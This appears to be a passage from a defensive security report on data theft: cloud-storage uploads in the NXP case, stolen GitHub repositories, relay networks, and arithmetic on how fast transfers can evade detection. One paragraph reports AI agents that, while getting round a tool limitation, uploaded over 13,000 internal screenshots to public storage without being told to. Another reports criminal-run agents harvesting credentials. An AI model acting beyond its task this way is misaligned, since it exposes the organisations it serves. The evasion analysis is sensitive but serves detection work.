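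CyCraft's paper mentions cloud services only as hosts for the intruders' command servers. The evidence of uploads to cloud storage comes from a January 2021 report by the Dutch security company Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group. According to Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms*, the group sent small amounts of data through Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that it used to control the victim's machines. It compressed larger collections and uploaded them to a OneDrive account. It also had its own program for uploading to OneDrive, Dropbox or Google Drive. MITRE ATT&CK's *Chimera* (2020) records the command channel and the OneDrive uploads as separate methods.

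Fox-IT and NCC Group worked on their cases between October 2019 and April 2020. They had only moderate confidence that a single group was behind the cases, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. In *Threat Attribution*, CyCraft is more confident that this was the group it had tracked in Taiwan. The altered RAR program appeared in both sets of cases, as did 42 of the 67 techniques CyCraft compared. CyCraft acknowledges that Chinese groups share tools, which makes such matches less conclusive. Its comparison also lists cloud-storage uploads among the shared techniques, although its original paper describes no such uploads.

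Fox-IT's report mentioned a European chip company without naming it. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had been inside NXP, a large chip maker based in Eindhoven, from late 2017 to early 2020. According to a summary of NRC's findings in Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, the intruders worked during Chinese office hours. They compressed and encrypted mailboxes and network drives, then copied the archives to Google Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox. GBHackers, a security news site also drawing on NRC's story, says they took new material every few weeks. If that means every three weeks, they made about 35 uploads in two years, with long quiet periods between them. A defender would probably have found nothing in a single ordinary week but might have noticed the repetition by comparing several months.

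NXP learned of the theft through another company's investigation. In autumn 2019 the airline Transavia discovered an intrusion into its reservation systems, and Fox-IT's investigation found connections between Transavia's systems and internet addresses in Eindhoven. Computable describes the intruders as connecting from Transavia to Eindhoven, whereas van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, describes connections coming from NXP's addresses. In both accounts, a connection between two victims led to the discovery, and the uploads to cloud storage played no part in it.

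NXP told investors in its 2019 annual report that it had become aware of a compromise in January 2020. It was still evaluating how much and what type of data was affected, but did not believe the compromise had caused material damage. According to Shilov's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, NXP later confirmed the theft of intellectual property and maintained that the damage was not material. GBHackers reports NXP's reasoning that the data is too complex for anyone to reproduce the designs easily. That may be true, but NXP had an obvious interest in saying so. Van Gerven writes of "large amounts" of sensitive data but says it isn't clear which designs or software the group stole. NXP afterwards strengthened its network monitoring and restricted how staff could download and copy data.

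### Commands and bulk uploads

A report that a group "uses Google Drive" may mean that the group uploads stolen files there in bulk, or that it uses the service to send commands to its malware, which takes very little traffic. Two reports from 2026 are mainly about commands.

Check Point Research's *Silver Dragon Targets Organizations in Southeast Asia and Europe* (2026) describes a group, probably part of the Chinese group APT41, that has attacked mostly government bodies since at least mid-2024. Its GearDoor backdoor signs in to a Google Drive account in which each infected machine has its own folder. The operators leave commands there as files, and the backdoor uploads the results. By default, it connects every ten minutes. One command makes it encrypt and upload a chosen file, so the operators can also use the channel to steal documents one at a time.

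In May 2026 Cisco Talos described UAT-8302, a Chinese group that has targeted governments in South America and southeastern Europe. One of its backdoors takes commands through OneDrive and can upload files, but Talos does not describe any bulk theft by that route. Another can read a GitHub repository or a profile on the gaming site GameSpot to find its command server.

An alert on volume would miss this command traffic. Its regularity is a better sign, but Google's and Microsoft's own synchronisation programs also contact their servers regularly, so a defender needs to know which program is making the connection. For bulk uploads, MITRE ATT&CK suggests looking for an unusual program that reads large files and then sends data to a storage service. Fox-IT's Christo Butcher told Duo that Chimera's malware hid inside legitimate processes, so it might have evaded that check.

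Attackers also still upload data in bulk. MITRE ATT&CK, citing an account from March 2026, lists an attempt by the Iranian group MuddyWater to send data to Wasabi, a cloud storage service. Command traffic may predominate in recent reports partly because analysts can learn what a backdoor can do by taking it apart, but need the victim's records to learn how much data it sent.

Code hosts can also receive stolen data. Datadog Security Labs describes a password-stealing toolkit that uses GitHub repositories as encrypted drop points. Legitimate software can leak data this way too. The security firm Glow Labs found that autonomous AI agents, while trying to get round a limitation in a command-line tool, had put more than 13,000 internal screenshots and screen recordings from over 300 organisations into public storage. A company whose developers use such agents may therefore find uploads that the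 agents made without being told to, with no intruder involved.

### Theft from a code host

Many companies keep their source code in repositories on GitHub, a code hosting service. Anyone with a working password or access token can download a repository to a machine anywhere. The data travels from GitHub to that machine, so it need not cross the company's network edge.

*Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports that hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and employee information from Meta's repositories. InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the breach, adds that the credentials belonged to one employee. About 99% of the stolen information was business data, including code for some of Meta's products. Meta said that the hackers had not broken into its internal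 systems, so monitoring its own outbound traffic would probably not have recorded the theft.

The theft from CrowdSec, a French security company, shows how long such a copy can go unnoticed. This account follows The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026). On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's software packages, which stole passwords and tokens from the machines of developers who installed them. CrowdSec believes one of those machines was the laptop of an employee who was about to leave the company. On 22 May, someone used a token from his GitHub account to copy about 170 private repositories. He had just left, but CrowdSec had kept his access open so he could finish some work. It removed the account three days after the copy.

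CrowdSec learned of the theft only after the code appeared on a forum on 16 September, 117 days after it was copied. Its other systems had shown nothing suspicious because it had already withdrawn the former employee's access to them. The one earlier sign came on 17 August, when someone tried to use a credential contained in the stolen code. The credential gave them very limited access, and they got no further. A company can plant a fake credential in its code so that any attempt to use it raises an alert, like a decoy file.

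GitHub itself lost around 3,800 private repositories after an employee installed a malicious version of a code editor extension, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*. The TanStack attack also gave intruders access to a limited set of OpenAI's internal repositories. In November, The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026) reported a theft from the password-manager company 1Password, again through an employee's GitHub account. In the Meta, CrowdSec and 1Password cases, the thief needed only one person's access. Giving each employee access only to the repositories they work on would limit such a theft, but it would also mean more access requests and some delay when people change projects.

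### What the provider's logs can show

For hosted code, the important logs are those that record each repository download, with the account or token used, the time and the source address. Logs of new tokens and newly authorised applications also matter, since an intruder may add either to keep access after a password change. A developer normally downloads only the few repositories they work on, so an account that copies 170 in a day should stand out, unless it belongs to a known build or backup system.

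Similar records can help detect the theft of documents. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group called Storm-2949 that used compromised accounts to take files directly from victims' OneDrive and SharePoint storage. In September, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions that began with an unusual sign-in. The intruder then added a new authentication method to the account, made heavy use of Microsoft Graph (the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data), and downloaded files and email. Any of these steps can be innocent, since people travel, replace their phones and download whole folders to new laptops, but all of them together on one account within a short time are much more suspicious.

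Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) found that every intrusion it examined that got past the edge of a cloud environment involved valid accounts. The log of such a theft may show only accounts downloading files they are allowed to access. A record of failed or forbidden access therefore won't be enough, and the defender also has to compare each account's activity with its own baseline.

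The records also have to exist when someone needs them. CrowdSec found no trace of the token in the GitHub logs it could check, and the token no longer existed, but GitHub's support staff were able to trace its history. It is unclear whether the records had expired or customers could never see them. If logs were kept for 90 days, the record of the download would have expired on 20 August, almost four weeks before the code appeared on the forum. Companies can guard against expiry by copying the provider's logs to their own storage as they arrive, but that doesn't help with events the provider never shows them.

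Large files in cloud storage, including model weights, raise the same problem. An intruder with the right permissions may be able to copy them to another account at the same provider, over the provider's own network. That traffic doesn't pass through the company's gateway, so the storage service's access log may be the only record of the copy that the company can get.

When an intruder uploads files to their own account, the company's audit log for the service does not cover that account. The provider can see the account and may act without being asked. In 2022, Microsoft detected and disabled activity by POLONIUM, a Lebanon-based group that was abusing OneDrive in attacks on Israeli organisations (Microsoft, 2022). A victim that identifies the receiving account can ask the provider or the police to preserve its contents, which may be the best evidence of what the intruder took.

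### The defender's options

| Option | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the company's accounts on a service | Decrypting sign-in traffic; exceptions for partners and customers | Theft through a stolen company account |
| Limit uploads per user | Delays for staff who move large files | Small thefts, and large ones spread over days or accounts |
| Review provider audit logs | Fees, storage and analysts' time | Uploads to an intruder's own account |
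| Block a service | Loss of its legitimate uses | Uploads to any service still permitted |

A company can restrict a cloud service to its own accounts by having its gateway add a header to each sign-in request, naming the organisations whose accounts are allowed. The service then rejects all other accounts. Microsoft and Google both support this, but some services don't, and the restriction doesn't apply to machines that can reach the internet without going through the gateway. At NXP, it might have stopped the intruders from uploading to their own OneDrive accounts. They could still have switched to Dropbox, or uploaded the archives to a stolen employee account and downloaded them from outside. Using an employee account would have left a record in an audit log that NXP could read, so account restrictions and provider logs work better together than alone.

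Upload limits slow theft and give defenders more time to detect it. With a limit of 5 GB a day per account, an intruder using one account would need 200 days to upload 1 TB. With eight accounts, the number compromised at the second victim CyCraft described, it would take 25 days. The limit has to apply to all storage services combined, or the intruder can use up the allowance on one and move to the next. Some employees will regularly need more than 5 GB, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts gets the larger allowance too.

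Blocking a service causes little disruption if nobody in the company needs it. Nine entries in MITRE ATT&CK's list mention the file-sharing service MEGA or its synchronisation program, and many companies could block it without much complaint. A company that runs on Microsoft 365 can't block OneDrive as easily. Staff who lose a convenient service may also switch to one the company doesn't know about, which makes the baseline less reliable.

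None of the three controls on uploads would have prevented a download from GitHub to an outsider's machine. For such downloads, the company has to control access at the provider by closing accounts promptly when people leave, making tokens expire quickly and accepting connections only from its own network addresses. With the address restriction, an intruder who has a stolen token must route the download through the company's network, where flow records and upload limits apply again. Remote employees must also connect through that network, and outside build services need exceptions. A stolen token still works from any address given an exception.

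## Relays that receive stolen data, from hop points to ORB networks

A provider's log records the source address of each download, but that address often belongs to someone who had no part in the theft. Intruders commonly connect through relays, as APT1 did with its hop points. When a backdoor sends files out through a relay, the victim's flow records show the relay's address. The intruder's address appears only in the relay's connections or, if several relays are chained, in those of the relay closest to the intruder.

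The connection can also start from outside. An intruder with a stolen password may log in to the company's remote-access gateway through a relay and download files. The flow record then shows an incoming connection that carries gigabytes outward. A company that examines only the connections its own machines open would miss this, so it needs to count outgoing bytes on incoming connections too.

### From hijacked servers to shared networks

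The hijacked servers that APT1 used as hop points cost the group nothing, but a server's owner could discover the intruder or let investigators monitor the traffic. A rented server avoids that problem and usually has a fast connection. But the hosting company has a record of the customer, and if only one group uses the server, investigators who find its address in two victims' networks can link the intrusions.

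*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) is the main government guidance on what came next. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published it in April with agencies from nine other countries. It describes a major shift among Chinese groups over the past few years, from infrastructure that each group obtained for itself to large networks of hijacked devices that someone else provides. The NCSC believes most Chinese groups now use these networks.

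Mandiant analysed these operational relay box (ORB) networks in May 2024 and found, according to CyberScoop, that contractors or other administrators in China run them and that several hacking groups may share one. Some networks consist of rented servers, some of hijacked devices and some of both. MITRE's *FLORAHOX Activity* (2025) describes a mixed network that sends traffic through rented servers, compromised routers and nodes of Tor, an anonymity network.

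The administrators of an ORB network manage its machines from a server called the controller. Customers enter the network through a relay node, often a rented server. Their traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and leaves through an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. Stolen data would take the same route in reverse. The exit node would receive it first, and would be the only part of the network to appear in the victim's flow records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* describes SPACEHOP, one of the networks Mandiant analysed. Several Chinese groups used it, and it had exit nodes in places including the United States, Europe and the Middle East.

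An exit node's address may not stay in use for long. Mandiant found that an address in an ORB network can last as little as 31 days, according to Computer Weekly. The contractors seem to compete partly on how much of their network they can replace each month.

### Raptor Train and Integrity Technology Group

In September 2024, the FBI disrupted Raptor Train, an ORB network of more than 200,000 devices. Its devices included home and small-office routers, web cameras, video recorders, firewalls and network storage devices, according to the NCSC. Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company, managed the network. The US Justice Department (2026) alleges that the company created the network with a variant of Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, and used it to scan other networks for weaknesses, among other things.

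The Justice Department made that allegation on 8 October 2026, when it announced the seizure of Microscan, the company's scanning tool, and FishHub, a phishing tool. *The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations* (Riddle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI regards Integrity Technology Group as the true identity of Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory issued the same day with other American agencies and six foreign governments, is more cautious and uses one label, "the threat actors", for both the company and the hackers it "enables". As The Hacker News points out, the advisory doesn't specify which of them carried out each intrusion, and calls their methods only "consistent with" Flax Typhoon's.

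The advisory accuses these hackers of stealing email and credentials from organisations around the world. It dates their intrusions back to at least January 2021, but gives no dates for individual thefts and no victim count. The company had already rejected American accusations in January 2025, when it told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that US sanctions against it had no factual basis.

### Hiding access and carrying data

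A report that hackers used a relay network to steal data may mean that they reached the victim through the network or that the stolen files travelled through it.

*FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one example, QTRouter, a network of hijacked devices, commercial proxy services and rented servers. QTRouter made intrusions appear to come from outside China, possibly from near the target. In August, the Justice Department (2026) seized domain names belonging to QTRouter and a related scanning platform, and named NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims of the group behind them. None of this establishes that stolen files went through QTRouter. China's foreign ministry said the American statement lacked evidence, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026).

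The best evidence that relays carry bulk data is still from APT1, whose hop points passed terabytes of archives while Mandiant watched. There is less evidence for ORB networks. The NCSC states that hackers have used them to exfiltrate data, but gives no volumes and doesn't name a particular theft. Riddle and Tucker write that Raptor Train helped hackers steal sensitive information, which could mean that it carried the stolen data or that it helped them break in. MITRE's *SPACEHOP Activity* (2025) records that hackers used the SPACEHOP network to break in and to relay commands. A claimed theft from a supercomputing centre in Tianjin would be a much larger example, but it remains unverified.

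The hackers in the October advisory stole large amounts of mail. IntelFusions' *Seven nations expose Chinese firm fueling global email theft* (2026) describes a script that collected the mail through an interface of Microsoft's mail server, and identifies the script's command server. The article doesn't link the botnet to the transfer of the stolen mail.

Bulk transfers through ORB networks may be more common than these accounts suggest. A victim's records trace the data only as far as the exit node, and someone examining a hijacked router may find only encrypted traffic passing through.

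### What a home router can carry

A relay must upload every byte it receives, so its upload speed limits how fast it can pass on stolen data. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. Even so, APT1's largest known theft averaged about 2 Mbit/s, which is a fifth of the capacity of a home router that can upload at 10 Mbit/s. A single home router could therefore carry a large theft over several months, though the household might notice poorer video calls.

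In a chain of routers, the slowest one sets the speed. An intruder in a hurry could divide the data among many chains. If a network has N devices that can each upload at rate u, and every byte passes through k of them, then:

maximum total rate = N × u ÷ k

If each device uploads at 10 Mbit/s and each chain has three devices, 100 chains (300 devices, or 0.15% of the number in Raptor Train) could together carry 1 Gbit/s. They would move 1 TB in 2.2 hours, with each of the 100 exit nodes receiving 10 GB. The victim's own internet connection would then probably limit the speed.

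Home bandwidth therefore complicates a fast bulk theft but doesn't rule it out. The intruder has to track which part went to which router, and resend parts when a router drops out. Most home routers also have too little storage to hold a large archive, so they must pass the data on as it arrives. A rented server with a fast connection and a large disk is simpler, so an intruder might well use home routers for access and rented servers for the files.

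Cloud storage further reduces the need to send bulk data through routers. Chimera's uploads went directly from its victims to services such as OneDrive. An intruder who does this can use relays just to hide who signs in to the account, and the victim's flow records will show only the storage service.

### Why address blocklists age

A blocklist works against an ORB network only while the listed addresses remain in use. Suppose every address lasts 31 days and investigators discover each one at a random point in that period. If a company receives the list 14 days later, 55% of the addresses are still active (1 − 14/31). After 31 days, none are. Mandiant gave 31 days as the short end of the range, so a real list would probably age more slowly, but new exit nodes would also keep joining the network.

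Sharing makes the problem worse. A group may use several networks, each with potentially hundreds of thousands of devices, so blocking one network may just send the group to another. Some networks also have legitimate customers, according to the NCSC, and a hijacked router still carries its household's ordinary traffic. A company that blocks a relay's address may therefore lock out a customer or one of its own employees.

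The NCSC recommends threat feeds that update as relay networks change. It also suggests that the most exposed organisations map these networks, for example by using flow records collected upstream to find new nodes. Most companies would have to buy that service, because their own flow records show only connections to and from their own network.

Old addresses are still useful for searching stored records. Roughly 40 of the October advisory's 58 pages list indicators of compromise, which are traces an intruder leaves, such as addresses and domain names. A company can compare these with its past traffic and perhaps find a theft it missed. It needs flow records that go back far enough, and it needs to know when each address was part of the network, since a match from a year earlier may be traffic from an innocent household.

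### What still works

The NCSC mostly gives advice about incoming connections. It recommends that companies establish what normally connects to their remote-access gateways, and asks whether they would expect connections from home broadband addresses. The same question is useful for outbound traffic, because there is rarely a good reason for a file server or build machine to send 10 GB to a home or small office.

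Remote employees complicate this because the company sends gigabytes to their home addresses every day as they download work files. That traffic normally passes through the remote-access gateway, so the company can examine it separately and compare each account with its own baseline. An engineer who downloads 3 GB from their usual home address is less suspicious than one who downloads it from a new address while still connected from the usual one. None of this helps if the exit node is a rented server, because its address belongs to a hosting company.

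A company can also look for first-seen destinations, meaning outside addresses that a machine has never contacted before. An ORB network that replaces its addresses every month keeps producing new ones, so the turnover that weakens a blocklist helps this method. At the average rate of APT1's largest theft, about 21 GB a day, a single exit node would receive around 660 GB in 31 days. If the intruder spread the same traffic over 100 nodes, each would receive only about 210 MB a day, so the company should add up everything a machine sends to new destinations rather than judge each address separately.

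Large websites and cloud services also change addresses often, so they would trigger many false alarms. Grouping addresses by the company that operates them removes most of these false alarms. But grouping all of a broadband provider's customers together would hide the exit nodes among them, because they would all look like one familiar destination.

Device fingerprints can help identify the machine behind an unfamiliar address. The NCSC suggests tracking networks by their banners (the text a device returns when another machine connects to it) and by their digital certificates. An address that has just received 10 GB deserves urgent attention if it belongs to an outdated router of a model common in a known ORB network. Companies can look up the device in commercial databases of internet scans without probing a stranger's router. But an innocent household may own the same router, and an ORB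 network's administrators can change its certificates once a report has exposed them.

Requiring a certificate from any machine that connects remotely, as the NCSC recommends, can also help keep intruders out. A relay gives an intruder a plausible address but not the certificate stored on an employee's laptop, so a stolen password alone no longer gets them in. An intruder who already controls that laptop may still pass the check, and the check doesn't stop a backdoor that connects outward.

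### What a seized relay can show

What investigators can learn from a relay depends largely on the kind of machine it is.

| Relay | Bulk transfers | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked company server | Usually fast | Archives, connection logs and the intruder's tools |
| Rented server | Usually fast | The same, plus the hosting company's customer and payment records |
| Home router | Limited by upload speed | Malware and current connections, some of which a restart may erase |
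| Network storage device | Limited by upload speed if in a home | Possibly whole archives |

A relay that still has the archives is the most valuable find, because investigators who can open them may be able to establish exactly which files left. Those files are a minimum for the theft, since others may have been deleted from the relay or sent by another route. If several groups share the network, archives on the same disk may come from more than one of them.

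Connection logs are less informative but can still link a victim to a theft. If a relay received 40 GB from the victim and sent almost exactly 40 GB to another address during the same hours, it very probably passed the data on. Investigators can then examine the second address. This comparison works even when the data is encrypted, as long as someone kept flow records for both connections.

According to IntelFusions, the FBI also obtained an archived database of stolen email from government bodies, police agencies, health systems and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. In some cases, the hackers had allowed access to stolen mail only from IP addresses in the Chinese city of Xiamen. IntelFusions doesn't identify the machine that held the database, so it may not have been a relay. The database could reveal victims who had never noticed a theft, but mail missing from it could still have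 been stolen.

Shutting down a relay network doesn't necessarily produce this kind of evidence. QTRouter's routers logged in to administration servers through domain names, so seizing such domains can disable a network without giving investigators the devices or their contents. To see new thefts, investigators have to leave a relay running and monitor it, as Mandiant did with APT1's hop points. Files keep leaving while they watch, unless they warn the victim. If the victim then cuts off the transfer, the intruder may realize that someone is watching the relay.

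## Slow transfers and fast ones

The faster a transfer runs, the more data leaves while investigators watch a relay or a victim works out what an alert means. An intruder who sends data slowly can hide it in ordinary traffic but has to stay undiscovered for longer. A fast transfer is easier to notice but may finish before anyone acts.

Sending one terabyte over 300 days takes 3.3 GB a day, or about 0.3 Mbit/s, less than most video calls use. Sending it in one day takes about 93 Mbit/s, nearly all of a 100 Mbit/s line. APT1's largest known theft averaged about 2 Mbit/s, much closer to the slower rate.

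### A race against discovery

Suppose the defender has the same chance p of discovering and stopping the theft on each day, and that the days are independent of each other, like rolls of a die. The intruder gets through one day with probability 1 − p, and through all T days with probability:

chance of finishing = (1 − p)^T

The table applies this to a theft of 1 TB.

| Length of transfer | Average rate | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
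|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93 Mbit/s | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 30 days | 3.1 Mbit/s | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 300 days | 0.31 Mbit/s | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 |

A slower transfer is harder to notice, so p should fall as T rises, but going slower helps the intruder only if p falls by a larger factor, roughly, than the transfer rate does. A one-day burst with a 5% chance of discovery succeeds 95% of the time. If the intruder spreads the transfer over 300 days and the daily chance of discovery drops to 0.1%, a fiftieth of what it was, the theft succeeds only 74% of the time. The daily chance would have to drop to about 0.017% for the slower transfer to do as well as the burst.

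An alarm with a fixed threshold can produce that kind of fall. One set at 10 GB a day will catch the 30-day transfer, which sends 33 GB a day, but miss the 300-day one. But many discoveries have nothing to do with the transfer rate. A network upgrade exposed the long intrusion that CyCraft investigated, and NXP learned of its theft through an airline's investigation. Every extra day gives the defender another chance of such a discovery, so beyond some point going slower makes the intruder more likely to be caught.

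An intruder who doesn't finish may still get a lot. With p at 1%, an intruder who spreads the transfer over 300 days has only a 5% chance of taking the whole terabyte, but takes about 310 GB on average. A third of a design archive could be very valuable, while a third of a model's weights is much less useful because running the model normally takes all of them.

A late response also does more harm when the transfer is a burst. A day's delay lets the intruder take another 3.3 GB in the slow transfer, but all of the data in the burst.

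### Why the days aren't independent

Mandiant's dwell times allow a rough test of the formula. If every intrusion had the same constant chance of discovery, the 2025 median of 14 days would imply a chance of 4.8% a day, and only about one intrusion in 8,000 would last longer than six months, whereas about one in nine did in Kutscher's figures.

| Time since entry | Share of intrusions discovered | Implied daily chance |
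|---|---|---|
| First week | 41.5% | 7.4% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0.2% |

The last column shows the average daily chance of discovery for intrusions that had already lasted that long. It falls by a factor of more than 30. The figures cover discovery of any malicious activity, not just transfers. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, which probably makes the later percentages too high.

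The most likely explanation is that some intrusions are easier to detect than others. Defenders discover the easy ones early, and those that remain are mostly in places where monitoring is poor. A slow theft is therefore more likely to succeed than the average daily chance of discovery suggests. Suppose a company monitors half of the routes out of its network, and an intruder picks a route without knowing whether it is monitored. The daily chance of discovery is 2% on a monitored route and zero on the others. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives the 300-day thief a 5% chance of finishing. The real chance is 50%, because an intruder on an unmonitored route always finishes.

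Even on a monitored route, a transfer that goes undetected one day may go undetected every day. A steady transfer that stays under a fixed threshold today will stay under it tomorrow. If the company recalculates its baseline from the past month's traffic, the theft gradually becomes part of the baseline. An analyst who has dismissed the traffic as a backup once will probably do so again. By contrast, a detector that adds up traffic over months becomes more likely to raise an alert as the total grows.

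The BRICKSTORM intrusions, which lasted 393 days on average, took place largely in such blind spots. Kutscher describes intruders cloning a company's virtual machines and reading data from the clones without switching them on, so the security software inside raised no alert. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes a year-long campaign that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor against IT service providers and other companies. The backdoor hid its command traffic inside ordinary encrypted web sessions.

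Logs can also exist but be of little use. In another Mandiant case, the client's logs showed all cloud-bound traffic from a compromised part of the network as coming from a single address. Investigators couldn't tell which traffic came from the compromised machines, and no one could have built a baseline for each machine.

### Quick extortionists and patient spies

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked on more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025. The median time from an intruder's entry to confirmed data theft was two days. The fastest quarter of cases took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier.

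Palo Alto Networks' announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), presents this as attacks becoming four times faster, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The share of thefts that began within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. Few cases fell between one and five hours, so a shift of a few percentage points moved the boundary of the fastest quarter a long way.

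The 72 minutes run from entry to the first confirmed theft, which may be small, so they don't measure how long a bulk transfer takes either. Kutscher says that in many of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the stolen data included passwords and information about the network that would help the intruders get further in. A gigabit line can carry at most 540 GB in 72 minutes, even if the intruder spends none of that time looking for files.

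Palo Alto Networks doesn't separate extortion from espionage in these figures, but the fastest cases reported elsewhere mostly involve criminals. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. CrowdStrike also describes an intrusion in which data began leaving within four minutes of entry. In the first half of 2026, a criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account (CrowdStrike, 2026). The group was attacking cloud applications that employees reach through a single company login.

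Extortionists can hurry because they are going to tell the victim anyway, so they only have to finish before someone stops them. A spy usually wants to come back for next year's designs, and so has more to lose from being discovered. Mandiant's median dwell times, nine days for ransomware and 122 for espionage, fit this explanation. None of the ransomware cases lasted more than a year.

However, a long stay doesn't prove the transfer was slow. A spy inside a network for 122 days may spend 121 of them exploring and send everything out on the last night. The defender then has months to find the intruder but only hours to notice the transfer.

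Even fast criminals need hours to move terabytes. Kutscher describes a 2025 case that began when someone visited a compromised website. About 70 minutes after the infection, the first group of criminals passed its access to a second, which started work about 45 minutes later. The second group stole passwords, spread through the network and took terabytes of data using ordinary programs for copying files to cloud storage, then destroyed the backups and encrypted the company's systems. Kutscher doesn't say how long the transfer took, but 2 TB would have taken at least 4.4 hours on a gigabit line.

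### How AI agents shorten the sequence

Palo Alto Networks attributes part of the acceleration to AI. Its own staff simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes. The evidence from real cases is weaker, and includes attack scripts that looked as if a model had helped write them. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches became a direct result of AI.

Criminals also got faster at handing access to one another. In 2022, the median time between one group's break-in and the handover to another group was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group often installed the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection. If a company waits a few hours to investigate a minor malware alert, a more dangerous intruder may already be in its network.

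Better evidence comes from a case that Google described in September, reported in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). A criminal group broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task step by step. The agents collected thousands of third parties' credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, they fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without a human operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

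In this case, agents sped up the steps that come before a bulk transfer. Credentials take up very little space, so the case isn't evidence that agents can move a terabyte unnoticed. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

AI can't make the victim's internet connection faster. Transferring 1 TB over a gigabit line still takes 2.2 hours. If the earlier steps take two days, the transfer is about 4% of the total time. If agents cut those steps to 25 minutes, as in the simulation, it is 84% of the total time. Most of the time defenders have to act would then fall during the transfer, if the stolen data is large.

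Agents could also reduce the work that slow thefts take, though Google's case did not involve them. A person has to keep checking on a 300-day transfer, resending failed parts and replacing lost connections, but an agent could do this unattended.

The Hacker News also mentions several extortion operations that stole proprietary AI data, including models and source code. AI companies therefore need to plan for extortionists as well as patient spies.

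### Long records for slow transfers

To detect a slow theft, a company has to examine traffic over a long enough period. The 300-day transfer adds 3.3 GB of traffic a day, an amount many machines send for ordinary reasons. The total reaches 300 GB after 90 days and 1 TB by the end, perhaps mostly from a machine that has no reason to send anything. A company that keeps records for 90 days can never see more than 30% of this theft at once.

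Kutscher notes that some organisations keep their logs for 360 days, but the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasts longer than that. Detailed records from the detection software on desktops and servers are typically kept for only 7 to 30 days, because longer storage is expensive. He recommends copying some of these records to long-term storage, starting with logins, programs run and access to sensitive files. Flow records are also worth copying because they are compact.

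Copies of the logs should be kept on a separate system, with an alert if any source stops sending. Mandiant investigated one group, probably working for a government, that deleted login records from the machines it used and stayed undetected for years. Keeping logs longer doesn't help with a route that nobody records, so a company may gain more by logging its routers and virtual-machine hosts than by keeping its existing logs for another year.

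### Automatic stops for fast transfers

For a burst, the important number is how much data leaves before someone or something stops it.

| Time until the transfer stops | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.75 GB | 7.5 GB | 75 GB |
| 30 minutes | 22.5 GB | 225 GB | 2.25 TB |
| 2 hours | 90 GB | 900 GB | 9 TB |

One of Mandiant's clients removed an intruder within two hours. That is a good result for a human team, but the client's security staff were already on high alert because they were still dealing with an earlier ransomware attack. An intruder who started sending data immediately over a gigabit line could have taken 900 GB in two hours.

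Fast connections therefore need an automatic response. Palo Alto Networks recommends deciding in advance which actions a system may take without approval, such as isolating a machine or cancelling an account's access tokens. The company has an interest in this advice because it sells products for this purpose, but the arithmetic in the table supports the recommendation. Cutting one connection isn't enough if the intruder can resume from another machine with the same stolen account.

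False alarms are the main drawback of stopping transfers automatically. They can interrupt a backup or a delivery to a customer, and staff may switch the system off after a few such interruptions. Emergency measures by people can be even more disruptive. Kutscher describes companies disconnecting their own login systems to stop ransomware from spreading, which amounts to a self-inflicted outage.

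A gentler option is to slow a suspicious transfer until someone has checked it. At 10 Mbit/s, an intruder gets 4.5 GB in an hour, compared with 450 GB on an unrestricted gigabit line. If the transfer turns out to be a backup, it finishes late, but nobody has to restart it.

An automatic stop also affects slow thefts, because it limits how fast an intruder can move data without triggering it. If the system reliably stops anything above 50 GB a day, moving 1 TB takes at least 20 days. If each day carries an independent 1% chance of discovery by other means, the intruder would still finish 82% of the time. A limit of 5 GB a day would stretch the theft to 200 days and reduce the chance of finishing to 13%, but it would also interrupt far more legitimate transfers.

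## Covert channels and how little they can carry

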